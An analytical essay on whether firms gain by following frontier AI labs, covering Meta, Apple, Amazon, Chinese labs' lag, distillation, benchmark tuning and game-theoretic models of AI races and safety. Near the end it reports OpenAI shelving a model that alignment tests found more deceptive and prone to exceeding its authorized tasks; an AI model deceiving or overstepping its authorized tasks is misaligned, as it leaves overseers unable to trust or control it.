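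UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes four decades of later studies with conflicting results. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers do best when both the market and the technology change slowly, which is hardly true of AI. A later study of European mobile operators found that pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived. But network effects can protect a leader even from fast followers. Marvin Lieberman now thinks that giants should probably be fast followers, while startups have to pioneer at least a niche. Markides and Geroski's *Fast Second* (2004) similarly argues that most established companies are better at scaling up a new market than at creating one.

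Nadella's lag of three to six months is at most a tenth of the five-year lag in Golder and Tellis's postwar categories. After five years, a follower can see which design won and hire people who built it. A follower that wants to be six months behind has to order its chips, and perhaps start training, before the leader's model comes out, so it avoids fewer of the leader's mistakes. But a short lag also gives the leader less time to lock in customers. The older research is therefore only a rough guide to AI, and the useful questions are Teece's: does the follower own something the labs can't easily get elsewhere, and will several labs compete to sell it a model?

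### Meta

Meta came close to putting Teece's theory into practice. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained in an open letter why Meta published the weights of its Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving a model away, and outside developers would improve the tools around Llama. Zuckerberg also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed model. He cited Meta's experience with Apple, whose rules and fees had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone.

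Zuckerberg expected Llama to be the most advanced model in the industry from 2025, so he never meant Meta to stay behind permanently. But Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out that April. Meta had also entered a different version in a public chatbot ranking from the one it released, which damaged trust in its results. It postponed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

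*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg has since said that Meta committed up to $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him it would work, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026).

The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and was better at coding and using tools (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it trained in a gigawatt-scale data center. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the overhaul began fourteen months earlier and claims leading results for personal and professional agents, memory and coding. Google took twice as long to retake the lead after ChatGPT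 appeared, though Meta claims to lead only in those areas, not overall. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder through its own API and coding tool, much as the closed labs do.

Meta compared Muse Wonder Full, a version of its new model, with the older Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort. It tested both on the kinds of tasks it had focused on in the last stage of training and on tasks it had not targeted. When the two models did equally well on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others, which Meta attributes to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. If this is generally true, a follower with a fraction of the compute could match a leader on popular benchmarks and still do worse on new kinds of work.

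Catching up has been expensive. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. This $15.5 billion increase was larger than the increase in quarterly revenue, which was about $13.3 billion. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Not all of the spending is for Muse, since Meta also needs data centers to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

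Meta has also started to compete on price. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), its small model Muse Ember, released in November, matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the estimated cost per task. Nadella expects followers to supply cheap models for routine work, but they may have to compete with Meta, which spends like a leader.

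Meta probably gave up following because Zuckerberg has long feared depending on another company. Weak sales can't be the reason, because Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, the year Llama 4 failed. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, reports that Zuckerberg and Wang want Muse agents to shop for people. An agent that chooses products could replace much of the browsing during which people see advertisements, and whoever supplied it would then stand between Meta and its users. Meta could probably buy a frontier model, but OpenAI and Google compete with it for users, so good terms would be hard to get. The same fear led Zuckerberg to support open models in 2024 and, after Llama 4, to pay for a frontier model of his own.

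Teece's theory explains Meta's results better than it explains Meta's change of course. Meta owned the audience, and its business kept growing while its models were mediocre. It changed course because that audience might move to an AI agent, and building the agent itself may not remove that danger. Wallace notes that Meta's own shopping agents could disrupt the advertising that pays for them.

### Apple

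Apple stayed behind and spent little. In June 2024 it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features including writing tools, notification summaries and a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. The new Siri would draw on a person's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple advertised it with that year's iPhones. In January 2025 Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts after one of them attributed a false headline to the BBC, and in March it postponed the new Siri because the assistant was not reliable enough.

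Apple filled the gap with other companies' models. Siri could already pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models, which would run on Apple's devices and private servers, on Gemini. The companies did not publish a price, but press reports put it at about $1 billion a year and said that Anthropic had asked for several billion. For comparison, Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $1 billion every two or three days.

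Apple got these terms because it could offer access to its customers and had several labs to choose from. More than two billion Apple devices are in use, and Apple decides what an assistant may see and do on them. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari. The search and AI model deals cover different things, but their prices suggest that access to Apple's customers is worth far more than a model that several labs can supply.

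The delay did little visible harm to sales. Apple's revenue rose 6% to a record $416 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025, while its capital spending was only about $13 billion. In the following quarter, before the Gemini agreement, iPhone revenue rose 23%. Customers who wanted a better assistant could install ChatGPT on their iPhones, so they did not need to leave Apple.

Of the three firms, Apple best supports Teece's theory so far. It controls an asset that AI companies want and cannot easily copy, and it buys the part that several of them can provide. IBM was in a similar position in the early 1980s. Apple would be in trouble if people came to care more about their assistant than their phone, or if Google's models became so much better than the rest that Apple could no longer threaten to switch. Google would have good reason to use that power, because it also makes Android,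 the main competitor to the iPhone's software.

### Amazon

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a hedge against the possibility that a lab takes most of the profit. Between September 2023 and November 2024, Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main supplier of computing. AWS sells access to Claude and to Amazon's own Nova models, introduced in December 2024. Amazon promoted Nova mainly on price, saying the models cost at least 75% less than the best ones in their class on AWS. The Nova models have not led the general rankings, and MBI Deep Dives thought in November 2025 that Amazon probably had no path to models that would. Even Amazon's improved Alexa assistant, announced in February 2025, used Claude alongside Nova.

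Amazon's annual gain from a lab is roughly

stake × rise in the lab's value + profit margin × the lab's spending on AWS.

Suppose that Amazon owns 10% of a lab whose value rises by $100 billion, and that the lab spends $10 billion on AWS. Amazon would gain $10 billion on its shares. At AWS's 2025 operating margin of about 35%, it would also earn perhaps $3.5 billion in operating profit, or less if the lab had negotiated a large discount. Actual gains have been of a similar size. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment, close to the $11.4 billion of operating income that AWS earned from all its customers. The investment gain was on paper, though.

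Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's public offering, about half a percent of the company would be worth that much. Amazon surely holds several times that share, since investors valued Anthropic at well under $100 billion when Amazon bought in. Amazon's own Nova models could hardly have earned as much in the same time.

The shares also protect Amazon in the case that worries Nadella most, where one lab pulls far ahead. If that lab is Anthropic, Amazon's stake rises in value. If models become commodities, the stake should fall, but cheaper models may lead companies to use more cloud computing. Amazon has less protection if a different lab wins, but it has some, because OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years.

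Amazon's complementary assets are weaker than Apple's because several companies rent out computing power, and Anthropic also uses Google's and Microsoft's. Teece's theory implies that Amazon can demand good terms only while capacity is scarce. Amazon has tried to make itself harder to replace with Trainium, its own AI chip. Anthropic writes software for Trainium and advises on its design, so both companies would lose by separating. Teece recommends that inventors take a minority stake in a critical asset they can't afford to buy, but here Amazon, which owned the assets, took a stake in the inventor. His theory predicts that Amazon would profit from renting out computers, but much of its gain came from its shares in Anthropic, which spent heavily to lead. If Anthropic fell behind, the value of those shares and Amazon's cloud revenue would probably both fall.

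## How fast Chinese labs catch up, and what following does to the race

Apple and Amazon follow by buying from the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, so Chinese companies build their own. These companies have become the closest followers of the American frontier. They include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, which makes the Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot.

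### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had kept o1's methods secret, but DeepSeek, which had fewer chips, reproduced the result within months. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, partly because investors had read that DeepSeek's training cost only $5.6 million.

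That figure is for V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's paper said. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Dylan Patel's research firm estimated at the time that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, about 90 times the published cost. A follower that budgeted only for the final training run would have far too little money.

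DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not follow forever. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. Nadella hopes to need only 5 to 20% of the leader's compute, but Liang's estimate suggests that followers don't automatically match the leader's efficiency.

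In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

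Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. It cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has around three trillion parameters. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights private, perhaps because it would rather rent the model to its cloud customers.

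### How to measure a gap in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a leader first reached the follower's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, was the first closed model on sale to reach that score. Moonshot was 52 days behind when it began selling K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind when it published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The last figure is larger only because Moonshot had not released anything better by then.

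Leaders release models every few weeks or months, so their scores rise in jumps, and the follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap. One can count the days since the release of the leading model that scored just above the follower, count from the one that scored just below, or, as scaling01 prefers, fit smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them. Raschka uses the first method, which gives the shortest gap. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and scored below 337, so the second method could put K3.1 Pro as much as 177 days behind on December 3.

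CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Because difficulty is estimated separately, models that took somewhat different tests can be scored on one scale. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

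The table gives CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The other estimates are from Raschka, who counted to the day each model's weights were released.

| Model | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 |

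The eight-month and two-month estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk by six months since April. Using a single index of its own, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four.

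### Copying, tuned scores and hidden models

A short gap may reflect how quickly a lab can copy a model, which is easier than building one unaided. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

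The release dates suggest that distillation is one of several reasons Chinese labs catch up quickly. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1, which is little time to train a three-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Fable's outputs could have shaped at most the last stages of training, although Moonshot could also have distilled earlier models. Microsoft has avoided distillation even though it has rights to OpenAI's models, so the two companies' lags may not measure the same ability.

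Distillation might also explain Kimi K3's odd weakness in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible cause. This is plausible if American labs' safeguards block most requests for such attacks, because a lab copying their models would then get few examples to learn from.

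Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, while CAISI estimated eight months. It tied GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

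Tuning may not explain all of that difference. Some public tests are so easy for current models that weaker ones score almost as well as stronger ones. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, which a benchmark built for last year's tasks won't measure. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models in August 2026 by dividing the history into eras and looking at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

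Unpublished tests are therefore the better guide, but outsiders may see fewer of them. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI could not publish some of its assessments.

Neither kind of test covers models that a lab keeps to itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. If every lab released its models late, the actual gap would be

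public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the public gap is two months, and the leader holds its model for four months before release while the follower holds its own for one, the actual gap is five months. Nobody outside the labs knows these delays, so two to eight months seems about as precise as an outside estimate of the gap for the best Chinese models can be.

### What close rivals do to safety

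*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of whether a close follower makes the leaders less careful. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

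Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the top team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Cutting safety is not worth it as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When the lead is small, halving it halves the leader's safety.

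The next table applies the paper's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2. Setting e = 1 means that each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and µ = 2 means that capability varies by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
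| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the paper, risk usually grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is nearly level with another has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would help. But when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

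By this logic, published estimates of the gap are a little dangerous. But the model allows only one choice and one winner, while real labs release AI systems repeatedly and can react to each other.

### Newer models with a leader and a follower

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the follower can race as long as it is behind, while the leader goes somewhat beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far beyond what is safe.

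A faster follower doesn't directly add danger while it is behind, since only the most capable AI creates risk in this model, but it shortens the time the leader is willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of firms knowing each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's later model seems closer to the present industry, where labs watch each other's releases, and it suggests that hidden internal models would be a problem for any agreement to slow down.

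*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or accept a moratorium. A country's odds of winning depend on its lead, and racing while its rival pauses multiplies those odds by a fixed factor. If that factor were about 2.7, for example, a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning would still have a 73% chance if it paused alone, while one with a 62% chance would fall to 38%.

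*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to a different danger, because human participants who were behind chose the faster, unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These participants had fallen behind in a race they wanted to win, so they resemble Meta after Llama 4, or DeepSeek, more than a company that has chosen to stay behind.

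### When following slows the race and when it speeds it up

If a company gives up trying to lead, the leaders have one rival fewer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this could matter. Labs divide their compute between research, customers and safety. Each gains from finishing early but counts only its share of the added danger. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

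Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's baseline has three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. With two labs it falls to 5%. They then put 11% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53%.

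Following can also reduce the advantage of being first. If cheap models soon match the leader's, customers have less reason to stay with the early leader, which means a smaller κ in Gan's formula. Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. If the chance started at 25%, there would be much less risk to remove.

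Cheap competition shrinks the prize for leading, which may make leading less attractive in the long run while making the next release more urgent. Gan's model, which has a single finish line, leaves out this urgency. Leaders earn most from their newest models. If a leader can charge a premium only until a follower catches up, it needs two releases a year to keep that premium when the gap is six months, and four when the gap is three months.

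Followers also help fund the race. Microsoft and Amazon invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and built data centers for them. The labs could probably have raised much of the money elsewhere, as the demand for Anthropic's shares suggests, but they would have struggled to replace the data centers as quickly. A cloud company can therefore speed up progress at the frontier even if its own models stay behind.

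The most direct harm from a close follower is that it leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Suppose a leader stops for four months to fix a dangerous model while the follower keeps its pace. A leader that was six months ahead resumes with a two-month lead, but one that was three months ahead resumes a month behind. Whether the follower would actually overtake the leader depends on how it got so close. A follower that relies on distillation would run out of better outputs to copy when it drew level after three months, and might get no further until the leader released something new. A follower that does its own research would keep advancing. The leader can't easily tell which kind it faces, and may hurry in either case.

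### The shelved OpenAI model and the White House accord

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI, one of the frontier leaders, had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

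OpenAI delayed the release with rivals close behind. While it waited, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. A leader can therefore sometimes delay even with a close follower, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the race models. But this was a short delay of one release, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The reports don't suggest that OpenAI stopped training, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a leader would accept a four-month pause in development.

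The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The chipmaker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the internal teams and auditors must be in place by December 31. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race at all. Even if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also put more into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

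Neither Microsoft nor the Chinese labs signed the accord. Their absence has made little difference to the pace so far, since the accord would not have slowed them either. While OpenAI, Anthropic and Google race each other, any one of them that wants to pause has to worry first about the other two, not about a follower months behind. Gan estimates that if one of three labs alone slowed to the pace that would suit all three, it would achieve only 27% of the risk reduction of a rule that bound everyone. Followers would matter much more if the leaders agreed to slow down together. A joint American pause would reduce risk more than one lab slowing alone, but it could last only as long as the participants' lead over the nearest capable lab outside it. Current estimates put their lead over the Chinese labs at two to eight months.
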